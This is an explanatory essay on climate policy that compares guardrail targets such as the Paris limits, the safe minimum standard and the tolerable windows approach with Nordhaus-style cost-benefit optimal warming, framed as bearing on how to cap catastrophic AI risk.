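# Guardrail targets and cost-benefit optimal warming in climate policy, and what they imply for a ceiling on catastrophic AI risk

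## Two ways to decide how much warming is too much

Governments and economists have used two different methods to decide how much global warming the world should accept, and the methods long gave very different answers. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments committed to holding the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and to "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C". In 2018, the American economist William Nordhaus shared the Nobel prize in economics. *Climate Economics Support for the UN Climate Targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, 2020) reports that he then considered the UN targets uneconomic or out of reach and thought the world should aim for 3.5°C in 2100 instead. The 2023 version of his model now puts the best level at about 2.6 to 2.7°C, and several economists who recalibrated the earlier version arrived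 at 2°C or less.

The Paris goal is a guardrail, an upper bound on a harm or cost that someone sets before comparing policies and that no acceptable policy may cross. (The 2°C figure goes back to a rough suggestion Nordhaus made in the 1970s; the European Union adopted it in 1996 and the UN climate talks in 2010.) Nordhaus's 3.5°C is the result of a cost-benefit calculation, which starts with no limit on warming. The analyst adds up the damage warming would do and the cost of preventing it, then looks for the path with the highest welfare. On that path, called the cost-benefit optimum, one more unit of emission cuts would cost exactly what it saves in damages.

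Both sides of the old dispute wanted governments to act. Nordhaus argued for a carbon tax of around $50 a tonne at a time when, as Hänsel and colleagues point out, most governments had tiny carbon taxes and many subsidized fossil fuels. He expected warming to eventually exceed 6°C if nobody acted. In *Projections and Uncertainties about Climate Change* (2018), he also judged that nations were unlikely to meet the 2°C target even with ambitious near-term policies. This judgment about feasibility is separate from the claim that meeting the target would cost more than it is worth.

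Regulators face the same choice with artificial intelligence. They could set a maximum probability of an AI catastrophe and rule out anything that exceeds it, or they could weigh the risk against AI's expected benefits and accept the level of risk that best balances the two. Climate researchers and policymakers have debated both methods for decades.

### How emissions become warming

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere because oceans and plants absorb only part of each year's emissions, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The temperature therefore depends, to a good approximation, on the total that people have ever emitted, not on this year's amount. Methane behaves differently because it breaks down in about a decade. According to the UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report for 2026, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global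 warming target* (2026), five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate amount to about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, or about 0.5°C per trillion tonnes.

A limit on temperature is therefore also a limit on total emissions, and climate scientists call what is left of that total the remaining carbon budget. For 1.5°C, EU Reporter's *Climate change* gives a central estimate of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) cites initial projections for 2025 of 38.9 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and industry and 4.1 billion from land-use change. At that combined rate of 43 billion tonnes a year, the budget would last about three years.

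It also follows that cutting emissions in half only slows warming, to roughly half the speed. Warming from carbon dioxide stops only when net emissions reach about zero, and bringing the temperature back down would require taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The UN Environment Programme estimates that returning to 1.5°C would mean removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes this century, eight years' worth of emissions, and is unsure that this can be done at that scale.

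### How warm it is and where it is heading

*State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), puts 2025 at 1.43°C (±0.13°C) above the 1850–1900 average, the usual stand-in for "pre-industrial". The WMO's figure for 2024 was 1.55°C, according to news.at's *COP31* (2026), and the first nine months of 2026 were at about 1.47°C, according to WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026). The final value for 2026 will probably be higher because a strong El Niño, a recurring natural pattern in the Pacific, is releasing heat from the ocean.

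Warming has already exceeded 1.5°C in one calendar year. Scientists judge the Paris goal on averages over decades, which smooth out events like El Niño, so that one year does not settle whether the world has missed it. Forster and colleagues separate the human contribution from natural swings and find that human-induced warming stood at 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.13°C would take a little under five years. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), the June 2026 summary of the study by the journal Earth System Science Data, projects that warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years.

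Two recent estimates of warming by 2100 agree closely. The UN Environment Programme expects up to 2.8°C under current policies, with more warming afterwards. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that scores governments' climate policies, expects 2.7°C, up from 2.6°C a year earlier, according to LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*. Both estimates would fall to 2.6°C if governments met their 2030 and 2035 pledges. Including every long-term net-zero promise lowers the UN estimate to 2.1°C and Climate Action Tracker's to 1.9°C, but those promises are the least certain.

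Even the lowest warming path that the UN Environment Programme still considers available peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century. It has a two-in-three chance of staying in that range and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, global emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges add up to a fall of 11 to 15%.

These projections show that policies almost everyone in the field considers inadequate would lead to less warming in 2100 than the 3.5°C that Nordhaus's 2018 calculation treated as optimal. Governments would have to weaken their current policies to reach 3.5°C, so anyone who still cites it as the economists' recommendation is citing a target that calls for less action than is already being taken.

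### The parts of a cost-benefit calculation

To weigh the harm from warming against the cost of preventing it, an economist has to express both in the same unit. A damage function converts a level of warming into a loss, usually a percentage of world output. Nordhaus's 2018 calculation used one that gave a loss of 2.1% of output at 3°C of warming. Hänsel and colleagues used one based on a statistical review of the published estimates, which gave about 6.7%, roughly three times as much, though both functions draw on the same literature. Nobody has observed a world economy at 3°C of warming, so every damage function relies on extrapolation.

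The other side of the comparison is the abatement cost, the cost of avoiding emissions. An abatement cost curve ranks the available measures from cheapest to most expensive, so it rises. Replacing an old coal plant with wind turbines comes early on the curve, and flying airliners without kerosene comes late. The curve was steep in Nordhaus's older model. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), the carbon price on his optimal path would have added about $1 to a gallon of American gasoline in 2050, and the price needed to hold warming to 2.5°C would have added $10. Clean technology has become cheaper since then, which flattens the curve.

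The costs of cutting emissions mostly fall now and the avoided damages mostly arrive later, so the analyst also needs a way to compare amounts across years. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits shrink when compared with present ones. A loss of $1,000 a hundred years from now counts as about $370 today at a rate of 1%, and as about $20 at 4%. Economists give two reasons for discounting. One is that people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will mean less to them. The other is that welfare itself counts for less when it comes later, which many philosophers reject. Hänsel and colleagues treat the discount rate as an ethical choice, separate from their corrections to the climate science.

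With damages and a discount rate in hand, one can calculate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The analyst runs the model once as it stands and once with an extra tonne emitted today, takes the difference in damages in every later year, discounts each difference and adds them up:

SCC = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here Dₜ is the extra damage in year t and r is the discount rate. Suppose for simplicity that the extra tonne does $1 of damage every year forever. The sum is then 1/r, so the same damage is valued at $25 with a discount rate of 4%, $50 at 2% and $100 at 1%.

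The social cost of carbon is also the right carbon tax on the optimal path. A company facing a tax of $50 a tonne will cut every tonne it can avoid for less than $50 and pay the tax on the rest. If a tonne costs the world $50, that is the right amount to cut. Hänsel and colleagues find that with higher damages and more weight on future generations, the optimal tax quickly rises to $100 or more.

An integrated assessment model, or IAM, is a computer model that links the economy, emissions and the climate, and in some cases climate damages. Nordhaus's is DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated Climate–Economy. In each period, the simulated economy produces output, the output causes emissions, a much simplified climate turns the emissions into warming, and the damage function subtracts a loss from the output. The program searches for the combination of investment and emission cuts that gives the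 highest discounted welfare over the whole time horizon. Many other IAMs have no damage function, so modelers can use them to find the cheapest way to meet a limit that someone else has chosen, but not to judge whether the limit is a good one.

DICE is small enough to run on a laptop, and it has been very influential, including on the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of the social cost of carbon. But it stays small by leaving things out. Hänsel and colleagues note that the simplest form of the model omits uncertainty and tipping points, which are levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes in a self-sustaining and often irreversible way. They expect that including such things would typically strengthen the case for fast and deep emissions cuts. A single figure for world output also doesn't show who loses. A failed harvest that ruins a million subsistence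 farmers barely lowers it, because those farmers had so little income to begin with. The economic parts of the model are also less reliable than the physical ones. Nordhaus has sharply revised his projections of output and damages from one version of DICE to the next.

### What "dangerous" means in the climate convention

The Paris Agreement builds on an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992 and which took effect in 1994. Article 2 commits the parties to stabilizing greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). They are to do so soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably.

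This clause has the form of a guardrail but gives no number. The drafters never defined "dangerous", and a lot of later work has tried to define it. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of the clause's history, collects the proposed definitions and finds that different examples of dangerous change suggest different limits on warming.

Better science alone probably cannot settle how much warming is too much. Suppose researchers established beyond doubt that 2°C of warming carries a one-in-ten chance of melting a particular ice sheet over several centuries. Someone living on a low island and someone living in a mountain city could both accept that finding and still disagree about whether 2°C is dangerous, without either making a scientific error. They would disagree about which losses are unacceptable and how large a chance of them is tolerable. The example is realistic because, as IPCC (2007)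 observed, vulnerability differs greatly between regions, and the people in the weakest economic and political position are often the most exposed.

A sharp physical threshold would make it easier to agree on a limit, since people who disagree about values might still agree to stay below it. But the UN Environment Programme warns that every fraction of a degree and every year spent above 1.5°C adds to the risk of irreversible damage. On that evidence, 1.5°C is one point in a continuous rise in risk. Even if there were a known threshold, someone would have to decide how far below it to stay.

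The limit can also be defined in terms of different quantities. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, listed greenhouse gas concentrations, temperature, sea level and ocean acidity as possibilities. The choice affects which policies help meet the limit. Cutting methane, for example, lowers the temperature but does almost nothing for ocean acidity, which depends on carbon dioxide.

Article 2 also allows governments to consider costs. The IPCC called the article's condition on economic development a double-edged sword, because both warming and expensive measures against it can harm development. Governments can therefore cite the same sentence to argue that a 1.5°C limit is too costly or that 2°C of warming is too dangerous. Cost-benefit analysis tries to settle that dispute by calculation, but the economist still has to decide how to value an island lost to the sea and how much a loss in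 2150 should count today.

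## The safe minimum standard in resource economics

Economists who study natural resources faced this valuation problem before climate economists did. Nobody can reliably price a plant that no one has examined, and once it is extinct, nobody can learn its value. In *Resource Conservation* (1952), Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at the University of California, proposed a floor that could be set without that price, which he called the safe minimum standard of conservation. He argued that people should not let soil, water, plants or animals decline to the point where the loss becomes economically irreversible, as Vaughn (1997) recounts in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*.

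Most later writers use a version of the standard that allows exceptions. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), Richard Bishop proposed that society should avoid species extinctions unless the social costs of doing so are "unacceptably large". Much of the later argument about the standard is over what counts as unacceptably large.

### The critical zone

Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote about renewable resources that can recover from moderate use but not from heavy use. He called the range between the two the critical zone, and meeting the safe minimum standard means keeping the resource out of it. Bishop (1972) explains in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor* that an animal species enters the critical zone when preventing its extinction becomes physically impossible or extremely expensive. About 60 condors were then known to survive.

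In *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (2000), Seidl and Tisdell point out that by "irreversible" Ciriacy-Wantrup meant economically irreversible, which depends on technology, on what people want and on social institutions. A polluted aquifer is irreversibly lost in his sense if engineers could clean it, but only at a cost far higher than anyone would pay. A resource may have to fall much lower before its loss is biologically irreversible. So even deciding where the floor lies requires an economic judgment, and a new technology can move it.

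He also thought it impractical to express most standards as a single number, because it was easier to prescribe practices, such as keeping drilling away from nests, than to name the smallest safe number of birds. He wanted governments to meet the standard at the lowest cost, which required estimating the costs but not the value of the resource.

His reason was that the uncertainty was too deep to express as probabilities. *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop, 1977) gives examples of this uncertainty. Scientists had screened only about 2% of flowering plant species for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. Some American states had paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs, which medical researchers later used to detect bacterial toxins. Economists can, however, estimate the cost of protection, which is like an insurance premium. Ciriacy-Wantrup expected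 this cost to be small if people acted early, since a remnant population is enough to prevent extinction.

### A game against nature

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop used game theory to make this argument precise. In a game against nature, a decision-maker chooses an action without knowing which state of the world will occur or how probable each one is. The minimax rule is to choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest.

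Bishop supposes that the worst possible loss from an extinction is $300 million. Assume that preserving the species would cost $100 million. The losses, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Choice | Species proves valuable | Species proves worthless | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Let it go extinct | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Minimax selects the option with the smaller worst case, which here is preservation. Preserving the resource costs C, and not preserving it could lead to a loss as large as L, so the rule selects preservation whenever C is less than L.

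The rule does not depend on how likely the species is to be valuable, so it can be applied when nobody knows that probability, but this also makes it extremely cautious. Bishop notes that a society following it strictly would pay $299,999,999 to avoid a possible loss of $300 million, even if the chance of that loss were one in a million and the expected loss were therefore $300. He thought this unreasonable. He also doubted that anyone could fill in the table, since the size of the worst loss is as uncertain as its probability.

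He therefore used the insurance comparison instead. A homeowner buys fire insurance if the premium is modest but accepts the risk of fire if the premium is exorbitant. The exception for unacceptable costs comes from this departure from strict minimax.

### The same choice as a lottery

The game-theoretic argument has a worse problem, and Bishop helped to find it. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, showed that two equally plausible games can represent the decision, and that minimax favors preservation in one and extinction in the other. The table above has the structure of an insurance policy. To turn it into a lottery, suppose that a disease will do $300 million of harm unless someone finds a cure, and that the species may or may not contain one. With the same cost of preservation, the losses are:

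| Choice | Species holds the cure | Species holds no cure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve it | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Let it go extinct | 300 | 300 | 300 |

In the worst case, society now pays for preservation and suffers the disease anyway. Under the minimax rule, society would therefore choose extinction even if preservation cost one dollar. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard is intuitively appealing but that game theory cannot justify it.

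In both tables, preservation is $200 million better than the alternative if the species is valuable and $100 million worse if it isn't. The only change is an extra $300 million of harm in the second column, which society bears whichever option it chooses. That harm shouldn't affect the choice, but it can under minimax, which compares the two options' worst cases even when they lie in different columns.

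In 1999 the economist Palmini proposed a fix, which Seidl and Tisdell discuss. Under his rule, minimax regret, the decision-maker calculates how much worse each choice is than the best choice in the same column, then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. In both tables, the largest regret is $100 million for preservation and $200 million for extinction, so the rule selects preservation. But it protects less, because it selects preservation only if C is less than L − C, that is, if preservation costs less than half of the possible loss. Minimizing the expected loss with even odds on the two columns gives the same cut-off. Seidl and Tisdell add that calculating regret still requires estimates of the losses, which nobody had.

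Equal odds also depend on how the analyst divides up the possible events, so they are not a neutral starting point. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott imagine a dam that might wipe out a species of fish by cooling the river. If the possible events are extinction and survival, equal odds give extinction a probability of one half. But the fish could survive either because the water stays warm enough or because new spawning grounds form downstream. If the analyst lists those separately, there are three events, and the probability of extinction falls to one third.

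### Ethics and the limits of calculation

Without game theory, the standard needs another foundation. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer argued in 1995 that it is an ethical restriction on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They examined three major schools of ethics and found, according to Bishop and Scott, that all three support considering such limits to protect future generations. In ordinary analysis, giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. Randall and Farmer wanted to exclude biodiversity from such trades, but they would still have let society relax the limit after an unusually thorough decision process.

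Bishop and Scott also argue from trust law. American courts expect a trustee to be more careful with a beneficiary's property than a businessman would be with his own, and to put preserving it ahead of increasing its value. If the living hold the earth's resources in trust for people who cannot yet speak for themselves, similar caution seems right. The analogy supports some extra caution, but we can't use it to calculate how much the living must spend.

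Other economists defend limits on grounds closer to cost-benefit analysis. Charles Perrings and David Pearce studied cases in which environmental damage jumps at a threshold. According to Seidl and Tisdell, Perrings and Pearce found in 1994 that maximizing net benefit in such cases pushes economic activity very close to the threshold. That is fine if everyone knows where the threshold is, but a mistake about its location would be disastrous. They concluded that society should set a margin of safety by ethical judgment and let markets allocate resources within it. This argument avoids the problem with minimax because it depends on a physical discontinuity rather than on how someone draws up a table.

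All of these arguments assume that an extinction could be very costly, which some economists doubt. R. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated in 1996 that one more species is worth about $33,000 to drug research, and that losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01% of projected world output. Bishop and Scott reply that the estimate covers only medicines and assumes that one drug can easily replace another. The estimate also uses a discount rate of 3%, at which a dollar lost a century from now counts as five cents. Moreover, the standard is meant to guard against the worst case, and an average value per species is a poor measure of that.

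### What counts as an unacceptable cost

Bishop estimated that protecting the condor would cost at most about $3 million a year, mostly from leaving oil in the ground. He noted that Americans spent about a hundred times as much on chewing gum. But he insisted that economists could only estimate the cost and put it in perspective, not decide whether it was too much. The public would have to decide, through its political institutions, how much to give up for later generations.

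In practice, the safe minimum standard is close to a careful cost-benefit analysis. Suppose measurable benefits such as recreation offset $2 million of the $3 million cost of preserving the condor, leaving a net cost of $1 million. A cost-benefit analyst would ask whether the unmeasurable benefits, such as the satisfaction of knowing that condors exist, are likely to exceed $1 million, and would favor preservation if unsure. Under the standard, the public would decide whether it is willing to pay $1 million. Bishop says both methods lead to the same practical criterion, which is to allow development only if the cost of avoiding extinction is unacceptably large.

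If "unacceptably large" costs are simply costs larger than the benefits, the standard becomes cost-benefit analysis. Several economists have read it that way and treat the standard as a way to identify cases that need closer study. Seidl and Tisdell object that this reading doesn't fit the approach of Ciriacy-Wantrup, who proposed the standard because he thought the benefits could not be measured well enough.

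The standard remains distinct if the limit on cost has another basis, such as a view of how much sacrifice it is fair to ask of people alive today. It then sets two guardrails, one on the loss of the species and one on the cost of saving it, and the limit on cost takes priority when they conflict. Preservation is still the default, so anyone who wants an exception has to argue for it. But a government that found every cost unacceptable could let one species after another die out without breaking the rule.

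Whether a cost is unacceptable also depends on who pays it. The German economist Ulrich Hampicke, whom Seidl and Tisdell cite, argued that in many conservation disputes in developing countries, the cost looks unbearable only because it falls on people who have very little, and that a fairer distribution of wealth would remove the objection.

### The snail darter and the whale

The United States has tried the standard both without and with an exception. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to ensure that their actions were unlikely to jeopardize an endangered species, with no exemptions. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court read the act as requiring the government to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". According to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption*, the court stopped the Tellico Dam, which was more than 80% complete, to save a small fish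 called the snail darter. Less than five months later, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, often called the God Squad, a panel of senior officials that could grant exemptions.

The exception stayed narrow for decades. The committee met only three times before 2026, and only one of its exemptions took effect, according to KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026). Applicants normally have to complete a formal consultation with the wildlife agencies and then a detailed exemption procedure.

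On March 31, 2026, the committee voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. One of the species affected is Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and numbers about 51. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had requested the exemption, arguing that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to stop production needed for national security. It was the first exemption on national security grounds (Nilsen 2026, *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*). Conservation groups called the vote illegal and the security threat manufactured.

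The committee members said they were obligated to approve the request because it came from Hegseth, according to Reuters' *Gulf Drillers Win Exemption From Species Law* (2026). They did not claim to have weighed the cost of protecting the whale against the risk of losing it. Section 7(j) of the act requires the committee to grant any exemption that the defense secretary finds necessary for national security. One official's finding thus replaced the social decision about cost that Bishop had in mind. How much protection the standard gives depends heavily on the procedure for setting it aside.

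The government is also giving costs more weight in routine decisions under the act. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) describes four proposed rule changes that would make it easier for officials to consider economic effects when deciding how to protect a species. The Washington Examiner editorial *Commonsense Endangered Species Act reform* (2026) reports that the administration had finalized two regulations under the act by late July.

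### From species to the climate

Climate guardrails have the same basic structure as the safe minimum standard. Someone sets a limit to prevent a loss that later generations could not undo, and economists then look for the cheapest way to respect it. Bishop and Scott mention a 1995 study in which Richard Woodward and Bishop explored how the standard might work for global warming, with carbon taxes used to meet it. That study is evidence that resource economists carried the idea into climate policy, but not that the people who chose the 2°C limit got it from them.

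The Paris goal has no cost limit above which governments may abandon it, whereas Bishop's version of the standard depends on one. A species also has a critical zone, even if biologists can't locate it exactly, while much of the harm from warming rises gradually. Ciriacy-Wantrup's insurance argument assumed a small premium. Seidl and Tisdell point out that he was writing when conservation problems were still mostly local, and they doubt that the costs are small now that the problems are global. Leaving the oil under one condor nesting area costs little because other fields can supply the same fuel. A limit on warming restricts fossil fuel use everywhere, so its defenders have to show that a much larger premium is worth paying.

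## The tolerable windows approach: limits first, policies second

A government that has accepted a limit on warming still doesn't know how much the world may emit next year. In the 1990s, German researchers developed the tolerable windows approach to work this out. It resembles the safe minimum standard, but it applies several limits at once, and these can include limits on the cost of climate policy.

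The German government's advisory council on global change (WBGU) first presented the method in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the first conference of the parties to the climate convention. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues then worked out the theory in *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999).

### Working backwards

Most climate models run forwards. The modeler assumes a future path of emissions, calculates the warming and leaves other people to judge whether they can accept it. If they can't, the modeler tries another path. Petschel-Held and colleagues point out that this trial and error can be slow, and that there may be no acceptable path among the ones the modeler happens to try. Their inverse method starts with the judgment and has four steps:

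1. Choose the guardrails. They can cover the climate itself, its effects (a minimum of food per person, for example) and the burden of climate policy, such as the fastest bearable rate of emission cuts.
2. Find the states of the world that satisfy all the guardrails at once. These form the tolerable window. A policy that breaks one guardrail is out, however well it does on the others.
3. Calculate backwards from the window to the emissions paths that keep the world inside it.
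4. Leave the choice among those paths to politics. Governments might pick the cheapest one or the one they consider fairest.

Scientists do the calculating, but Petschel-Held and colleagues want politicians, scientists and economists to negotiate the guardrails, because choosing them requires value judgments.

The formal version comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system. Let x be the state of the world, such as its temperature and the carbon dioxide in its air, and let u be what policy controls, such as the yearly change in emissions. A path is admissible if

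dx/dt = f(x, u, t), with u(t) ∈ U and x(t) ∈ D = D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ at every time t.

Here f is the climate model, U is the set of allowed controls, and each Dᵢ is the set of states that satisfy one guardrail. The window D is their overlap. The expression does not measure how good a path is, so a path that stays deep inside the window is as admissible as one that runs along its edge, and no benefit can make up for leaving the window.

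### The window of 1995

The WBGU began with two principles, the "preservation of Creation" and the avoidance of excessive costs. It used the first to set a limit on temperature. In the recent geological past, the global average ranged from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the Eemian, the warm period before it, and today's ecosystems took shape within that range. To be generous, the council extended the range by half a degree at each end, which put the upper limit at 16.6°C. Since the pre-industrial average was 14.6°C, this is the familiar limit of 2°C of warming.

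The second principle led to a limit on the speed of warming, because people and ecosystems adapt more easily to slow change. The council capped the damage at 5% of world output, roughly the share of national output that West Germany was then transferring to the former East each year. To convert this cap into a speed, the council used published estimates of the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which meant warming of about 0.2°C a decade. Most put the damage at 1 to 2% of output, but the estimates left out droughts, floods and storms, so the council judged that warming at this speed could cost the full 5%.

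It also assumed that adaptation becomes harder near the top of the temperature range. Within one degree of the upper limit, the permitted speed therefore falls:

maximum warming per decade = 0.2°C × √(16.6 − T)

At half a degree below the limit, this allows 0.14°C a decade, and at the limit it allows none.

### The emissions it allowed

Petschel-Held and colleagues ran the calculation with a simple model of carbon dioxide and temperature. They found that, over the very long run, humanity could emit about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC) after 1995, and that emissions would eventually have to fall to almost zero. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

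At the rate implied by the UN Environment Programme's figures, about 0.5°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, emitting that total would add 2.8°C to the 0.7°C of warming that had already occurred by 1995. The total fits under a 2°C limit in the model only because the emissions are spread over many centuries, during which the ocean takes up about 85% of the carbon. Around 45% of the emissions would have to come after 2200.

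The amounts available this century are much smaller, and they depend on the shape of the path. Petschel-Held and colleagues first looked for the path with the highest cumulative emissions. That path emits 125 GtC immediately, about 16 years' worth of emissions, and then follows the edge of the window, with a 25% cut between 2010 and 2011. It stays within every guardrail in the calculation, but nobody could carry it out, so they concluded that the list of guardrails was incomplete and required a smooth path instead. On the smooth path, emissions turn downwards from 2000, fall by 0.91% a year until 2155 and more slowly after that. It allows 370 GtC from 1995 to 2050 and 585 GtC to 2100, which by the same rule of thumb would bring warming to roughly 1.8°C.

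The WBGU also considered what would happen if emissions kept growing as usual for as long as possible. The climate would reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years, and the world would then have to cut emissions by about 40% within a few years. This path would allow total emissions of 820 GtC over two centuries instead of 802, a gain of only 2%.

### Corridors and safe paths

An emissions corridor shows the range of emissions levels that at least one admissible path reaches in each year. The modeler draws its upper edge by finding, separately for each year, the highest emissions on any admissible path.

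Someone with $1,000 to spend over a year could spend it all in any one month, so the corridor for their spending goes up to $1,000 in every month. But if they followed its upper edge all year, they would spend $12,000.

Emissions corridors work the same way. Petschel-Held and colleagues calculated one for the WBGU's window, assuming that emissions can change by at most 2% a year. Its upper edge in 2200 is about 6.1 GtC, not far below the WBGU's figure of 7.6 GtC for the mid-1990s. But the world could emit that much in 2200 only if it cut emissions by 2% every year until 2105 and then let them grow again. The points along the upper edge belong to different paths, and a world that followed the edge itself would break the guardrails. Every admissible path stays inside the corridor, but some inadmissible paths do too, so the modeler has to check each path as a whole.

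Petschel-Held and colleagues checked whole emissions paths of one simple type and found that emissions could keep growing as usual for at most 15 years, and only if cuts of 2% a year followed for a long time. If the world began to change course at once, the transition could take up to 30 years.

### When the window is empty

They then tightened the limit on the speed of warming from 0.2°C to 0.1°C a decade and found that no emissions path met all the limits. The world would have to accept faster warming or cut emissions by more than 2% a year.

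One of the method's strengths is that it can show when guardrails conflict. Each guardrail can look reasonable separately, and people may not notice the conflict until somebody does the calculation. A cost-benefit model would not reveal it, because the model trades the goals off against one another and still returns an optimum.

But the method offers no way to decide which guardrail to relax. The IPCC's *Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches*, part of the panel's 2001 assessment, lists the options. The region with the tightest limit could accept more climate change, perhaps in return for money to adapt. Governments could also agree to pay more for emission cuts, or make the cuts cheaper with more flexible policies. Negotiators who choose among these options are weighing climate damage against cost, a comparison the guardrails were meant to make unnecessary.

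### Later windows

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research coordinated an international project called ICLIPS to build better models for this approach. People would state how much climate change they could accept in their own region and how much income they would give up to prevent it, and the model would compute whether any corridor met all of these limits. The IPCC reports a set of corridors for the WBGU's window that allow emissions to fall by up to 4% a year. Waiting until 2010 to begin cutting emissions made the corridor much narrower. It narrowed further for rich countries if poorer ones did not have to make cuts until their emissions per person had caught up.

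Later studies set guardrails on particular kinds of harm. IPCC's *Guardrail analysis* (2007) describes work by Ferenc Toth and colleagues, who asked what it would take to keep climate change from transforming more than 30% of the world's ecosystems. If emissions grew as usual until 2040, that limit could no longer be met, even if people were then willing to pay a lot for cuts. To keep the loss of potential crop yields in South Asia below 10%, cuts had to start by 2015, a date that depended on a single climate model's projection for the region. Other researchers set guardrails as probabilities, such as a 5% chance of committing the Atlantic circulation to a shutdown.

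In 2006, the WBGU added guardrails for the oceans. Sea level should rise by no more than 1 meter in the long run and 5 centimeters a decade, and the pH of surface water should fall by no more than 0.2 units. *Carbon Dioxide Emission Pathways Avoiding Dangerous Ocean Impacts* (2012), by Kvale, Zickfeld and colleagues, tested these together with the 2°C guardrail. They also capped the rate at which the world could cut emissions, based on how fast Germany's fell after reunification. At that rate, no path met the 2°C guardrail if doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 3°C of warming, which was the IPCC's most likely value. To find one, they had to let emissions fall more than three times as fast.

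The WBGU kept the 2°C guardrail for decades, but the policy needed to stay within it became much stricter. In 1995, the council recommended emissions cuts of roughly 1% a year for more than 150 years. In *Climate Protection as a World Citizen Movement* (2014), it called for zero carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by 2070 at the latest. Part of the reason is that emissions kept rising. They were 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 11.7 GtC, in 2025. The 1995 calculation had also ignored methane and the other greenhouse gases, as the council acknowledged at the time.

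### Can a hard limit be rational?

Petschel-Held and colleagues concede to economists that someone maximizing welfare has reason to adopt a hard limit only if damages rise extremely fast at that limit. They thought such jumps in damages were possible, for instance if the West Antarctic ice sheet melted, but nobody could reliably say where they would occur. The danger therefore had to be represented as a gradually growing risk, which does not justify a hard limit.

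Kvale and colleagues show that a welfare maximizer who accepts a guardrail would have to believe in a damage function that is zero up to the limit and enormous beyond it. With a limit of 2°C, 1.9°C of warming would be harmless and 2.1°C would be catastrophic. Hardly anyone believes this, so defenders of the limit have to justify it as a rule for making decisions rather than as a description of the damage.

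Petschel-Held and colleagues appeal to Herbert Simon's concept of bounded rationality. Real decision-makers often lack the information to find the best option, so they decide what would be good enough and accept an option that meets that standard. Climate negotiators likewise cannot readily identify the policy that maximizes global welfare, because they would first have to agree on the value of a human life, the claims of future generations and each country's share of the burden. They can agree that certain outcomes are unacceptable without settling any of this. Petschel-Held and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came about in roughly this way, without a detailed comparison of costs and damages.

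This is a good argument for having a standard, but a weaker one for making it absolute. Suppose one path peaks at 1.99°C and another at 2.01°C for half the cost. The method accepts the first and rejects the second, which a sensible negotiator would question. In Simon's theory, people also lower their standards when nothing meets them, so a standard that costs too much to meet probably won't last.

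Petschel-Held and colleagues see their approach as a way to narrow the options before a further round of negotiation, and don't claim that it fully replaces cost-benefit analysis. They note that modelers could soften the edges of the window until it became an ordinary damage function.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Critics can fairly say that the council's numbers look arbitrary. The council added half a degree to the Eemian maximum in order to be generous. Without it, the limit would have been 16.1°C, or 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and the remaining long-run emissions in the model's equations would have dropped from 1,550 to about 980 GtC. More than a third of the allowance therefore comes from a round number. The argument from the past is also incomplete, because today's ecosystems developed within a certain temperature range but won't necessarily fail just outside it.

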